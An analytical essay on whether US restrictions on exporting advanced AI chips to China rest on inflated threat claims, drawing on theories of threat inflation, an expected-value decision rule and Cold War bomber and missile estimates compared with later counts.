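# Threat inflation and evidence standards in justifying AI chip restrictions

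## What the chip restrictions are and what counts as threat inflation

Since October 2022 the United States has required a government licence for sales of its most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and for most of that time the default has been to refuse one. This requirement is an export control, a rule that forbids the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or requires a licence for it. American officials defend it largely on military grounds, arguing that the chips would strengthen China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

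They may be right, but their argument resembles many that American officials and analysts made about Soviet weapons and technology during the Cold War. Some of those claims later proved too high, some proved too low, and some could never be tested. Political scientists call it threat inflation when somebody presents a threat as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence supports. Whether the case for chip restrictions inflates the threat depends partly on what the chips do and what the rules forbid.

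### What an AI chip does

A chip is a piece of silicon with billions of components that store, move and process data. A laptop's main processor handles varied instructions, a few at a time. An AI chip is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), first designed for video games, which does the same calculation on many numbers at once. That suits AI because the core of AI work is multiplying grids of numbers (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). In 2017 Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, added circuits that each multiply two four-by-four grids in one tick of the chip's clock, which takes 64 multiplications and additions. A modern AI chip has hundreds of these circuits, and a large data centre has thousands of chips.

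Developers use this processing power, known as compute, to train models and to run them. A model starts training as billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. The chips run examples through the model, measure how wrong its output is, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change the weights. A user supplies a question or an image, and the chips compute a response. A handful of chips can run a mid-sized model. The distinction matters for export controls because training produces a file of weights. If a company publishes that file, anyone can copy it, including an army that never owned the chips used to train the model.

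A chip can use the same multiplications to detect a tumour in a hospital scan or an aircraft in a radar return. GAO, Congress's audit office, lists both medical devices and weapons among the uses of advanced chips. Goods with both civilian and military applications are called dual-use, and the two uses are hard to tell apart from the outside. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that electricity use alone is not enough to distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, let alone one AI project from another.

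Physical simulation, including the simulation of nuclear explosions, has traditionally needed 64-bit numbers, while AI can use numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, while their 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years. So evidence that the newest chips speed up AI is not enough to show that they would speed up weapons physics.

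### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the October 2022 rule. It added the most capable chips, and computers containing them, to its control list and restricted the equipment for making advanced chips. It cited concerns about Chinese uses including nuclear weapons, missiles and military decision-making. It also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. The Bureau conceded that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. This is one reason it controlled the chips by their performance, regardless of the Chinese buyer.

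The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia then cut the speed at which its chips exchange data with one another from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified versions to China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In October 2023 the Bureau closed this loophole by judging chips on their total processing performance and their performance density, which is roughly performance per unit area of silicon. Nvidia responded with the H20, a cut-down H100 better suited to running models than to training them.

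In 2025 the second Trump administration first tightened the restrictions, then loosened them. In April it extended its licence requirement to the H20. By August it had approved H20 sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December it opened a licensing route for a stronger chip, the H200 (McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*). The Bureau of Industry and Security published the terms in January, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would now judge applications for the H200 and its equivalents case by case. The seller had to certify that shipments to China would not exceed half of what it shipped to American customers, an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the buyer had to screen anyone using them remotely. Del Sozzo and colleagues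 calculated that the loosening could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times.

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips over the internet if the chips were in another country, such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop this, which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length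 in bits of the numbers it handles. The January rule capped eligible chips at just under 21,000 units each, so the threshold equals about 570 chips at that cap. The Bureau also added licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

At the start of December 2026, the licensing route for H200 exports to China was still formally open, but few chips were being shipped through it. *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nvidia's then interim chief executive had told investors in mid-November that the company no longer shipped licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. Congress was also considering three bills to tighten the restrictions, but none had become law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal,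 2026) reported that legislators planned to attach them to the annual defence bill. One would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, another would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and the third would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment.

The timing of this push is relevant to threat inflation. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributes the bills' revival to a scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. The scandal is a reason for alarm about one company, but it provides almost no evidence of what the PLA does with chips. Huang did provide relevant evidence in the hearings that followed, when he acknowledged to senators that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

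### What counts as threat inflation

The usual definition of threat inflation comes from the political scientists Jane Cramer and Trevor Thrall, in their introduction to a 2009 collection of essays on American politics after the attacks of September 2001. They define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify. Because the definition requires an attempt, calling something threat inflation is partly a claim about motive, which is hard to establish.

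Chaim Kaufmann, writing in 2004 about the case for invading Iraq, described signs of threat inflation that a reader can look for in the argument itself. One is a claim that goes beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible. Another is a series of worst-case conclusions on largely unrelated questions, since honest analysis of such questions should sometimes be reassuring. Kaufmann also pointed to circular reasoning and to double standards, where officials accept weak evidence for a threat but demand strong evidence against it. In the chip debate, someone might reason in a circle that the PLA wants American chips, so they must be militarily important, and that because they are so important, the PLA must be getting them.

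Both definitions assume a disinterested analyst, and this debate has few. Nvidia earns money from sales to China, and the Bureau has rules to defend. McFaul and Bresnick, whose work on Chinese military purchasing is among the best public evidence, also argue for restriction. Such interests can lead people to understate a threat as easily as to overstate it. Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, yet McFaul and Bresnick found PLA units asking for them by model number. Understating a threat is also a fault, and the same tests apply in reverse.

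A warning can look like threat inflation afterwards even if it wasn't. Suppose an official warns in 2023 that the PLA will field AI-directed drone swarms within three years unless the United States stops selling China advanced chips. The United States stops, and three years later there are no swarms. Their absence alone doesn't show what was wrong with the warning, if anything.

The official may have exaggerated on purpose. Evidence for that would be a gap between public and private statements, such as an internal assessment that the swarms were ten years away. Deliberate exaggeration is the clearest case of threat inflation, and proving it usually requires leaked or declassified documents.

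Alternatively, the official may have been planning for the worst. A worst-case estimate describes the most dangerous plausible outcome rather than the most likely one, and people who design defences have good reason to want it. The estimate is honest as long as it is labelled as a worst case. But if a minister or a newspaper repeats it without that label, the public can mistake a possibility for a forecast. The threat is then exaggerated, even if everyone involved acted in good faith.

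The estimate may also have been an honest mistake, in which the evidence available in 2023 pointed to swarms and misled everyone who looked at it carefully. A single estimate seldom shows whether an error was honest. A long series is more informative, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, while a habit of inflation should leave most estimates too high. Even a series of high estimates is only suggestive, since a whole agency can share a mistaken assumption without anyone intending to mislead.

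The remaining possibility is that the warning was correct and the restriction worked. Swarms would be absent whether the forecast was wrong or the restriction prevented them. Telling the two apart requires evidence of an attempt that the restriction blocked, such as a programme the PLA cancelled for lack of chips or engineers' complaints about shortages. If nobody asks for this evidence, defenders of any failed warning can claim that the restriction worked. Critics make the same error when they count every threat that never arrived as inflation.

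### Four links from chip to battlefield

A military case for chip restrictions has to establish that the PLA gets the chips or models trained on them (access), that it applies them to a military task (use), that they improve its performance of the task enough to matter (effect), and that a restriction would reduce that improvement (denial). A single purchase request shows that evidence for one of these claims may not establish the others.

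McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory issued a tender, or public invitation to bid, for sixteen Nvidia H100s. The laboratory wanted the chips for modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with the help of two Chinese language models, one from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba.

The tender is good evidence that the laboratory wanted the chips but no evidence that it gained access to any. The H100 had been under export controls since October 2022, so a supplier would have needed smuggled or second-hand stock, or a licence that the Bureau was very unlikely to grant. A delivery record or a serial number in the laboratory's inventory would prove that chips arrived, but failing to find either would not prove that none did, because armies do not publish everything they buy.

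If the chips did arrive, the purpose stated in the tender is some evidence of how they were used. The modelling probably concerns how objects appear to radar and heat sensors, which is plainly of military interest. But the tender shows only what the laboratory planned. The laboratory might have run the project for a month and then used the machines for staff training, or for something more dangerous that it did not want to advertise.

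Even if the laboratory did exactly what it planned, measuring the effect of the chips would require comparing its models with what it could produce on the hardware it already had, then checking whether any improvement carried through to a missile or a decoy. The size of the order is a clue to the effect. The larger of the two language models has about 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory. Two chips can therefore hold the model and sixteen can run it comfortably, but training such a model from scratch on sixteen chips would take years. The laboratory was evidently counting on commercial companies to have done that training already.

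Denial is harder still to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the restriction. If the laboratory got its H100s, the restriction failed in this instance. If it did not, the restriction may have worked, or the laboratory may have bought Huawei chips, run the same published models on them and lost a few weeks. A military with priority access to the available supply could also find sixteen chips in any plausible national shortage.

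That last point mostly weakens one version of the case for restriction. McFaul and Bresnick rely heavily on another. As far as they know, commercial laboratories build China's most capable models, and PLA units adopt them, so slowing the laboratories would slow the PLA too. Access is much easier to show in this version, since DeepSeek's models were trained on American-designed chips and PLA units have requested those models by name, but effect and denial remain as open as before.

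To illustrate with invented numbers, if each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. An argument can therefore be convincing at every step and still be more likely wrong than right, so strong evidence on access doesn't settle the whole question. With two independent routes at 41% each, the chance that at least one works rises to 65%. The real routes are not independent, because doubts about effect apply to both, so the true gain is smaller. A restriction also doesn't need certainty behind it, because a 41% chance of a serious military loss may well justify some cost in lost sales.

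Public debate often does this. In November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study the security risks of trade with China, told legislators that China was trying to evade export controls to get the best chips for its military AI programme. It also said that China's gap in compute was substantial and "largely due to U.S. export controls", as Stan reported. The first finding concerns access, but it describes only an attempt to get chips, which may not have succeeded. The second is an important step towards denial, because it concerns the controls' effect on how much compute China has. Neither finding measures whether the PLA performs any task less well as a result.

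### Why people reach for the Cold War

Analysts compare the chip debate with the Cold War mainly because the Cold War claims can be checked. US intelligence agencies recorded their joint judgements on Soviet forces, along with any dissents, in National Intelligence Estimates. The government has since declassified many of these, so historians can compare the forecasts with later counts. The best-known finding is that the missile gap, a Soviet lead in long-range missiles that American politicians warned of in the late 1950s, did not exist. Claims about the PLA's use of AI can't be checked in this way because the American estimates are secret and most of the events they concern have not happened yet.

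The comparison has other weaknesses. A long-range missile is a finished weapon in military hands with one purpose, so a photograph of it is enough to establish two of the four links. Cold War analysts argued about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, how accurate they were and what Soviet leaders meant to do with them, but they could answer only the first question from satellite images.

Chips, like missiles, are physical objects that people can count. Ansari gives this as a main advantage of controlling compute, which is easier to detect, withhold and measure than data or algorithms. But the count stops being informative soon after the sale. A chip in a commercial data centre can serve a hospital and a weapons laboratory on the same day, and export controls do not in themselves give anyone a way to check. Even an analyst who knew the location of every Nvidia chip in China would not know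 how good the PLA was at using AI, because the capability that matters is mostly in software, which civilian companies write and anyone can copy once they publish it.

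## Theories of why military threats are overstated or missed

Analysts rely on judgement when they lack evidence, and political scientists and former intelligence officers have proposed several reasons why judgements about military threats go wrong. Each should leave different traces in the record, so it is possible to check, at least roughly, whether it affected a given claim. Most can cause underestimates as well as overestimates.

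### Hedging and budgets

During the Cold War, nobody explicitly asked American analysts whether they should describe the most likely Soviet threat or the most dangerous one. According to Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, they often leaned toward the most plausible worst case. This seemed prudent because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only lead the country to buy more protection than it needed.

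Hedging of this kind should make most errors overestimates, with the largest errors where information is scarcest. It can also lead estimators to keep postponing the predicted date of danger. Between 1946 and 1952, American estimators usually placed worst-case Soviet capabilities for an attack one and a half to two years ahead, and moved the date later as the years passed. If officials warned every year that the PLA was two years from AI-directed warfare, the warning would deserve suspicion.

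Organisations also have a financial motive to overestimate threats. An air force that reports more enemy missiles has a better case for buying its own. If this motive drives estimates, each service should be most alarmed by threats that would justify its own funding, and less alarmed by those that would justify funding another service. American estimates of Soviet long-range missiles fit this pattern, since the Air Force gave the highest figures and the Army and Navy gave much lower ones.

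Neither budgets nor hedging can explain some other errors. Garthoff attributes most of the mistaken force estimates of the 1950s to the military services, and several of those were too low, including estimates of Soviet ground forces and medium bombers. Services that inflated every threat for money would be unlikely to have undercounted the enemy's army. These underestimates probably came from thin evidence.

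In the chip debate, Nvidia's interest in selling to China conflicts with the interest of companies that sell AI to the Pentagon, which gain when the threat looks large. In an Oxford thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) discusses the claim that such companies are driving the competition with China and finds the evidence anecdotal.

### Leaders who choose what to release

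Shortly before Congress voted on war with Iraq in October 2002, the Bush administration released part of an intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons but kept forty caveats and dissents secret. In one dissent, the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to acquire were not for nuclear use. The tubes were central to the claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The administration declassified the dissents in July 2003, after the invasion.

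Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, lists this control over secrets as one of five reasons public debate failed. The president also had more authority on foreign policy than any critic, and the press, outside experts and the opposition party put up little resistance. The attacks of September 2001 had created a sense of crisis. Finally, the administration shifted the debate from whether the United States could contain Iraq in its region to whether Iraq might attack Americans at home.

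If leaders are inflating a threat this way, the secret record should contain caveats that are missing from the public one. Outsiders usually learn of these omissions too late. Kaufmann notes that far more leaks against the Iraq war came after the invasion than before it, and that serving analysts risk retaliation if they leak. The absence of public dissent from intelligence officers is therefore weak evidence that they agree with an official claim.

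Cramer (2007), in *Militarized Patriotism*, disputes Kaufmann's explanation of why the exaggeration worked, arguing that neither executive power nor public fear explains the Iraq case. Cramer stresses instead that a majority opposed to the policy had fallen silent by early 2002. Releasing more intelligence would help if Kaufmann is right, but would do much less if politicians already have the information and are afraid to use it.

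Leaders can also use their control over secrets to hide a real threat. A president who wants a trade agreement can withhold alarming intelligence as easily as reassuring intelligence. In 2025, the second Trump administration restricted H20 sales and then approved them within about four months, so alarming intelligence would have been useful to it at first and reassuring intelligence later.

### Mirror-imaging and bluff

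Mirror-imaging is the assumption that a rival plans as we do. It should lead analysts to predict forces that resemble their own side's but don't exist. In the mid-1950s, American analysts expected the Soviet air force, which had no experience of refuelling in the air, to build a large fleet of tankers for its bombers, as the American air force did. The fleet it eventually built was far smaller. Garthoff partly blames mistaken assumptions about what the Soviet military "required".

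The same habit can lead analysts to miss a threat that takes an unfamiliar form. An analyst who expects the PLA to buy AI as the Pentagon does, through large contracts with established companies, may overlook a laboratory that downloads a free language model and runs it on sixteen chips.

A bluffing rival, by contrast, wants to look strong. If a rival is bluffing, claims about its capabilities should rest on its own speeches and demonstrations, and should shrink once independent evidence arrives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) reports AI researcher Missy Cummings's warning that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake. A convincing fake could lead other countries to spend heavily pursuing something unachievable.

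Treating everything a rival says as bluff also causes errors. In January 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his armed forces numbered 3,624,000 and that he would cut them by a third. The American estimate at the time was 4,325,000. Some people in the CIA thought Khrushchev might be telling the truth, and Garthoff lists Soviet military manpower in the late 1950s among the substantial American overestimates. Rivals can also make themselves look weaker than they are by hiding a programme until it is ready.

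### The security dilemma

Two countries can frighten each other without making any of these mistakes. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes how many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe, even when all of them want only to keep what they have. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but any such navy could also cut Germany off from its trade and colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders saw it as a weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right about that, but that they often overlooked the threat their own fleet already posed to Germany.

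Unlike the other causes, the security dilemma can mislead a state even when its estimate of the rival's forces is accurate. The state errs by treating those forces as fixed, or as proof of aggressive aims, when they are partly a response to its own actions. The main sign of a security dilemma is timing, since the rival's build-up should follow the state's own moves. Garthoff found that American analysts almost never considered the possibility of a Soviet reaction. They took Soviet programmes as given, although American forces, and even the American response to the estimates, could change those programmes.

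A 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis quotes, shows how the omission gets into an analysis. It considered three outcomes for railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build. With only those outcomes considered, building was the obvious choice. The memorandum left out the outcome in which neither side builds, which would have kept Britain as safe as if both had built and saved it the money.

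According to Jervis, the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear that a rival will exploit one's restraint. States with a margin of safety can wait for clearer evidence. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's aims were plain before stopping it, but Austria, with strong neighbours on land, could not. A state can also underestimate a threat if its leaders think their own precautions are obviously defensive, because they will be slow to foresee how strongly a more vulnerable rival will react.

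Even a state with peaceful aims has difficulty reassuring its rivals. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that, except under narrow conditions, a state can reveal its motives only through concessions that endanger its own security. One of his cases is Khrushchev's troop cuts.

### When civilian and military technology look alike

With AI, China would have the even harder task of proving that a civilian data centre is really civilian. Kot calls the ease of telling civilian and military uses apart "distinguishability" and argues that it depends on the country as well as the technology. Distinguishability is lower when private companies answer to the state, which can press them to divert technology to the military, and when civilian and military industries share technology, staff and factories.

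Kot traces American policy through three periods. Under Mao Zedong, the line between civilian and military buyers in China hardly existed, and for most of that time the United States embargoed all trade. Under his successors, Chinese companies gained more independence, and American officials came to believe they could approve civilian sales while refusing military ones. Xi Jinping then tightened the party's hold on business and promoted "military-civil fusion", a policy of merging civilian and military industry. In Kot's account, American officials lost confidence that they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, which led to the country-wide rule of October 2022.

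The blurring between China's civilian and military industries is real, but its apparent extent depends on the figures used. Kot cites official Chinese sources saying that less than 3.5% of the relevant civilian companies took part in military development or production in 2016, and an American study of PLA purchases of AI equipment in 2020, in which private companies made up 61% of the known suppliers. Both figures can be true, because a Chinese technology company picked at random probably doesn't work for the PLA, but a company that sells AI to the PLA is probably private. Someone who knows only the 61% figure may come to suspect every company in China, and someone who knows only the 3.5% figure may think the problem trivial.

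Secrecy can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a military threat. Kot cites the argument that China can hide both its military weaknesses and its military intentions by buying foreign components through civilian companies. Analysts who can't see the weaknesses will overrate the PLA, while officials who can't see the intentions may license the sale of a component that ends up in a weapon. The direction of the error depends largely on whether people take missing evidence as a sign of concealment, which tends to make them overestimate the threat, or as a sign that nothing is there, which tends to make them underestimate it.

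Kot's evidence shows that suspicion and restrictions rose together, but not which caused which. Hostility toward China could have produced both, a problem Kot acknowledges. In the 1980s the United States supplied military technology directly to China because both countries feared the Soviet Union, which suggests that shared interests can matter more than the distinction between civilian and military buyers. A clean test would compare two periods of equal hostility, one in which that distinction was clear and one in which it was blurred, but such a pair may not exist. Civil-military integration is also not in itself a sign of aggressive aims, since Chinese planners modelled much of their policy on the close ties between American companies and the Pentagon.

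### Why some failures are unavoidable

Estimates would be unreliable even without all these pressures. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues that some intelligence failure is inevitable because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent and reforms decay. Leaders also dismiss correct estimates. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes Betts's conclusion that the crucial mistakes come most often from decision-makers, less often from analysts and seldom from those who collect the information.

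Betts calls the usual remedies, including worst-case analysis, mixed blessings because they solve old problems but create new ones. In May 1973, for example, the Israeli command thought an Arab attack was more likely than it later did in October, but no attack came in May. According to Betts, the chief of staff, David Elazar, was among those proved wrong, and he lost so much credibility that he couldn't persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right about the coming attack and they underestimated the risk.

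An unpleasant surprise can also lead people to overstate threats. The political scientist John Mueller, writing for Cato Unbound (2006), argues that people tend to treat such a surprise as the start of a trend, when it may be an aberration. For example, American estimates of Soviet missiles jumped after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Mueller makes the stronger claim that every threat the United States has accepted as significant in recent decades has been exaggerated. That claim is less convincing, because it leaves out threats that officials never took seriously enough.

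Judging a forecaster also requires weighing the consequences of the errors, not just counting the correct forecasts. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950 and told worried colleagues, year after year, that their predictions of war were wrong. He was mistaken only twice, at the start of each world war.

### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

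Officials therefore need to weigh the chance of a threat together with its size. Mueller and Stewart argue in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending* that judging a security measure requires considering the probability of an attack, the losses it would cause and how far the measure would reduce the risk. Officials can judge chip restrictions the same way.

Let p be the probability of the claimed military effect and L the loss if it occurs. Without a restriction, the expected loss is p × L. If a restriction would prevent a share r of that loss, its expected benefit is p × L × r. Let C be the cost of the restriction, including lost sales and any damage to American chipmakers. Restricting is then worthwhile when

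p × L × r > C

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C ÷ (L × r). Of the four links, access, use and effect all bear on p, while denial is what r measures.

Suppose, for illustration, that C is $10 billion, L is $200 billion and r is 0.25. The restriction is justified if the probability is above 10 ÷ (0.25 × 200), or 20%. If L is $1,000 billion instead, the threshold falls to 10 ÷ (0.25 × 1,000), or 4%. Officials who persuade people that the loss would be five times as large can justify the same restriction with a fifth of the probability.

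The table starts with an honest estimate that doesn't justify restriction, then shows how distorting the inputs reverses the decision. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Estimate | p | L | r | C | p × L × r | Restrict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 10% | 200 | 0.25 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Probability too high | 25% | 200 | 0.25 | 10 | 12.5 | Yes |
| Loss too high | 10% | 1,000 | 0.25 | 10 | 25 | Yes |
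| Prevented share too high | 10% | 200 | 0.60 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| Cost too low | 10% | 200 | 0.25 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| p, L and r each 30% too high | 13% | 260 | 0.325 | 10 | 11 | Yes |

The exaggeration in the last row is probably the hardest to catch. Nobody would object much to 13% in place of 10%, but three such exaggerations multiply and more than double the estimated benefit. Understatement works the same way. If the true probability is 25%, a chipmaker can defeat a justified restriction by persuading officials that the probability is 15%, or that the cost is 15 rather than 10.

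Government agencies don't always multiply the likelihood of an attack by its consequences when they assess risk. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, describe a system in which the Department of Homeland Security gave a possible terrorist target up to 80 points for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, then added up to 20 for the likelihood of an attack. A target that nobody would ever attack could still score 80 and qualify for protection. People arguing about chips make a similar mistake if they describe a terrible outcome at length without saying how likely it is.

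### The case for planning for the worst

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can accept this rule and still restrict on little evidence. If L is 10,000 in the example, the threshold drops to 0.4%. Their best argument is that missing a threat may be irreversible. An official who refuses a licence this year can grant it next year, but can't recall a chip that has already reached China or a model trained on it. If the PLA gained a decisive advantage, the United States might have no later chance to correct the mistake. So it makes sense to restrict first and relax the rules if the evidence turns out to be weak.

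The strength of this argument depends on the margin of safety. Jervis recalls the debate over whether the United States should rush to build a hydrogen bomb. Supporters said that if the Soviet Union got one first, catastrophe would be "all but certain". Opponents thought the American lead in other weapons was large enough for the United States to survive a temporary Soviet advantage. The two sides disagreed about L in the rule, so more evidence about the Soviet programme would not have settled the debate.

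Mueller and Stewart mainly object that people who imagine the worst outcome tend to act as if it were certain. They quote the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who points out that such thinking can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear power plant might melt down, but a country without one might run short of power and collapse. Likewise, the worst result of selling chips to China might be a much stronger PLA, while the worst result of refusing might be a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers and that no future restriction could reach. A worst case is useful only when it is compared with the worst case on the other side and there is some estimate of how likely each is.

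The wartime fear of a German atomic bomb supports both sides. It was the main motive for most of the scientists who pressed for an American bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article recounts that the fear was mistaken. In June 1942 Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

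The article nonetheless says the American scientists were right to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems correct. The estimate was an honest mistake, and a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons would have been so disastrous that even a small probability of one justified a large effort.

But the sprint did harm beyond its expense, which was 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. It brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, and Soviet spies stole its secrets, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb faster, though the article doesn't estimate how much faster. A precaution against a threat that did not exist therefore hastened the Soviet nuclear threat. Einstein and Szilard later described their part in the sprint as the greatest mistake of their lives.

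The security dilemma is the strongest reply to worst-case reasoning about chips. The simple rule assumes that a restriction leaves p unchanged, but China's leaders could read the restrictions as preparation for conflict and put more money into military AI than they otherwise would, which could raise p. Suppose that p is 25%, L is 200 and r is 0.25, so that the restriction brings a benefit of 12.5 at a cost of 10. If China's reaction raises p to 30%, the expected loss with the restriction is 0.30 × 200 × 0.75, or 45, compared with 50 without it. The benefit is then only 5, which is less than the cost. If p rises to about 33%, the benefit disappears.

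A restriction could also lower p, for example by convincing Chinese commanders that they can't count on a supply of chips and should plan without AI. Critics who appeal to the security dilemma therefore need evidence that China reacted to the restrictions, such as military AI programmes that it started or expanded after October 2022 and that its officials justified by citing them.

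## US estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles compared with later counts

American estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles can be used to check these theories of error because historians now know roughly how many of each the Soviet Union had.

### How to score an old estimate

In February 1992 the CIA's director, Robert Gates, promised that the agency would review for release every National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) on the Soviet Union that was at least ten years old. Steury (1996), a CIA historian, edited a collection of 41 such estimates on Soviet strategic forces. Agencies that disagreed with an estimate could put their own figures in a footnote, so we can score those figures separately.

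A forecast's score is the number of weapons the analysts expected by a certain date divided by the number that existed on that date. A score of 1 is perfect, 2 means the analysts expected twice as many weapons as there were, and 0.5 means half as many.

Many forecasts are given as "up to" a number, and it is harsh to score analysts on their upper limit. The later counts also come mostly from American intelligence, though they are better because the analysts had photographs of launch sites. The published record may also make the earlier analysts look worse than they were. The CIA's chief historian, Kay Oliver, notes in the foreword to Steury's collection that the printed extracts lean towards forecasts and leave out much of the description of current forces, where the evidence was more solid.

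Most of the later counts come from Garthoff, who worked on these estimates at the CIA in the late 1950s. He judges the agency's record to be good overall and probably the best of any agency's. He may be biased toward the CIA, but his figures mostly agree with the estimates themselves and with the agency's historians.

The table lists the main cases. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) could reach the United States from the Soviet Union, while a medium-range missile could reach Europe or Asia.

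| Date of estimate | Forecast | Later count | Forecast ÷ count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 850 tanker aircraft by 1959 | about 70 at most | 12 |
| March 1956 | 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959 | about 120 | 5.8 |
| March 1956 | 700 Badger medium bombers in the long-range force by mid-1959 | about 1,050 | 0.7 |
| December 1957 | up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | 125 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 ICBMs by mid-1961 | 4 | 35–50 |
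| February 1960 | 250 medium-range missile launchers from mid-1961 | 709 by mid-1964 | 0.4 |
| June 1961 | up to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964 | about 209 | 1.9 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 medium-range missile launchers by mid-1964 | 709 | 1.0–1.1 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 ICBMs by mid-1970 | 1,371 | 0.3–0.5 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 ICBMs by mid-1975 | 1,601 | 0.3–0.6 |

### The bomber gap

In 1954 American analysts expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. They assumed that Soviet designers would progress gradually from a copy of the B-29, an American bomber from the Second World War, to something like the new B-52.

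An air display near Moscow in 1955 changed US analysts' view of the Soviet bomber force. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* recounts that ten Bisons, jet bombers that resembled the B-52, flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, and observers thought they saw at least twenty. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts estimated that twenty in the air could mean forty in all. The ten were probably all the Bisons that existed. That July the Soviet air force also showed three Bears, heavy propeller bombers, and analysts concluded that a large build-up was under way.

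The analysts then had to guess how large the Soviet bomber force would become. In the NIE of March 1956 they called their evidence "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary", and said they had also relied on judgements of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would insist on being able to strike American nuclear forces, and would have to do so mainly with aircraft until 1959. The Soviets would therefore put great effort into building long-range bombers. From this the analysts projected 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959. A later 1956 estimate projected about 800 heavy bombers by mid-1960.

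The March estimate also contained a warning that the Soviet Union might concentrate on missiles instead. According to the CIA history, Soviet leaders were dissatisfied with the Bison, built fewer than 100 and had turned to missiles by the late 1950s. Garthoff puts the Soviet force at no more than 150 heavy bombers, plus 50 that served as tankers. The CIA history gives similar numbers, with about 100 Bears in service and many of the Bisons converted to tankers.

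The forecasts became a political issue known as the "bomber gap". In 1956 Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, held hearings on American air power, and Congress voted roughly $900 million more for the Air Force than President Dwight Eisenhower had requested.

That summer the CIA began flying the U-2, a spy plane built to fly above Soviet air defences. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain between 20 June and 10 July 1956, five of them over the Soviet Union. The photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviet Union already had almost 100 Bisons. The agency says this settled the controversy by the end of August.

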